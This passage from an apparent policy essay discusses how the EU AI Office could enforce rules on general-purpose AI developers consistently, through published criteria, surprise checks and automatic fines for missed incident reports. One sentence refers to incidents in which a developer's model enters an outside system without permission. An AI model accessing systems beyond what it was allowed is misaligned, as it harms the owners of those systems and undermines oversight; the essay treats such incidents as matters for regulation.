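The AI Office starts with one advantage over the ports. It judges every general-purpose model itself, so a company can't look for a more lenient inspector in another country. But a central authority can also apply the same favouritism everywhere, as the Commission's treatment of France shows, and a company can then turn only to the courts. Courts mostly hear from companies contesting their own penalties, and rarely from anyone objecting that a rival escaped one.

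Publishing criteria could help the AI Office decide more consistently which developers to question. It could announce that any developer whose model enters an outside system without permission will receive the same list of questions. Google and Meta would then get the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic got in November if their incidents fit that description. The AI Office could reserve some surprise checks for companies that report no incidents.

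Automatic enforcement suits breaches that anyone can verify. A missed deadline for an incident report could trigger a formal request within a week, and an unanswered request could trigger a small fixed fine. Deciding whether a company's safeguards were adequate requires judgement, and an automatic fine would punish a company as severely for errors in the test as for its own. In those cases, the AI Office could publicly explain why it closed a case without a penalty, since a company that avoids a fine has little reason to ask for an explanation.
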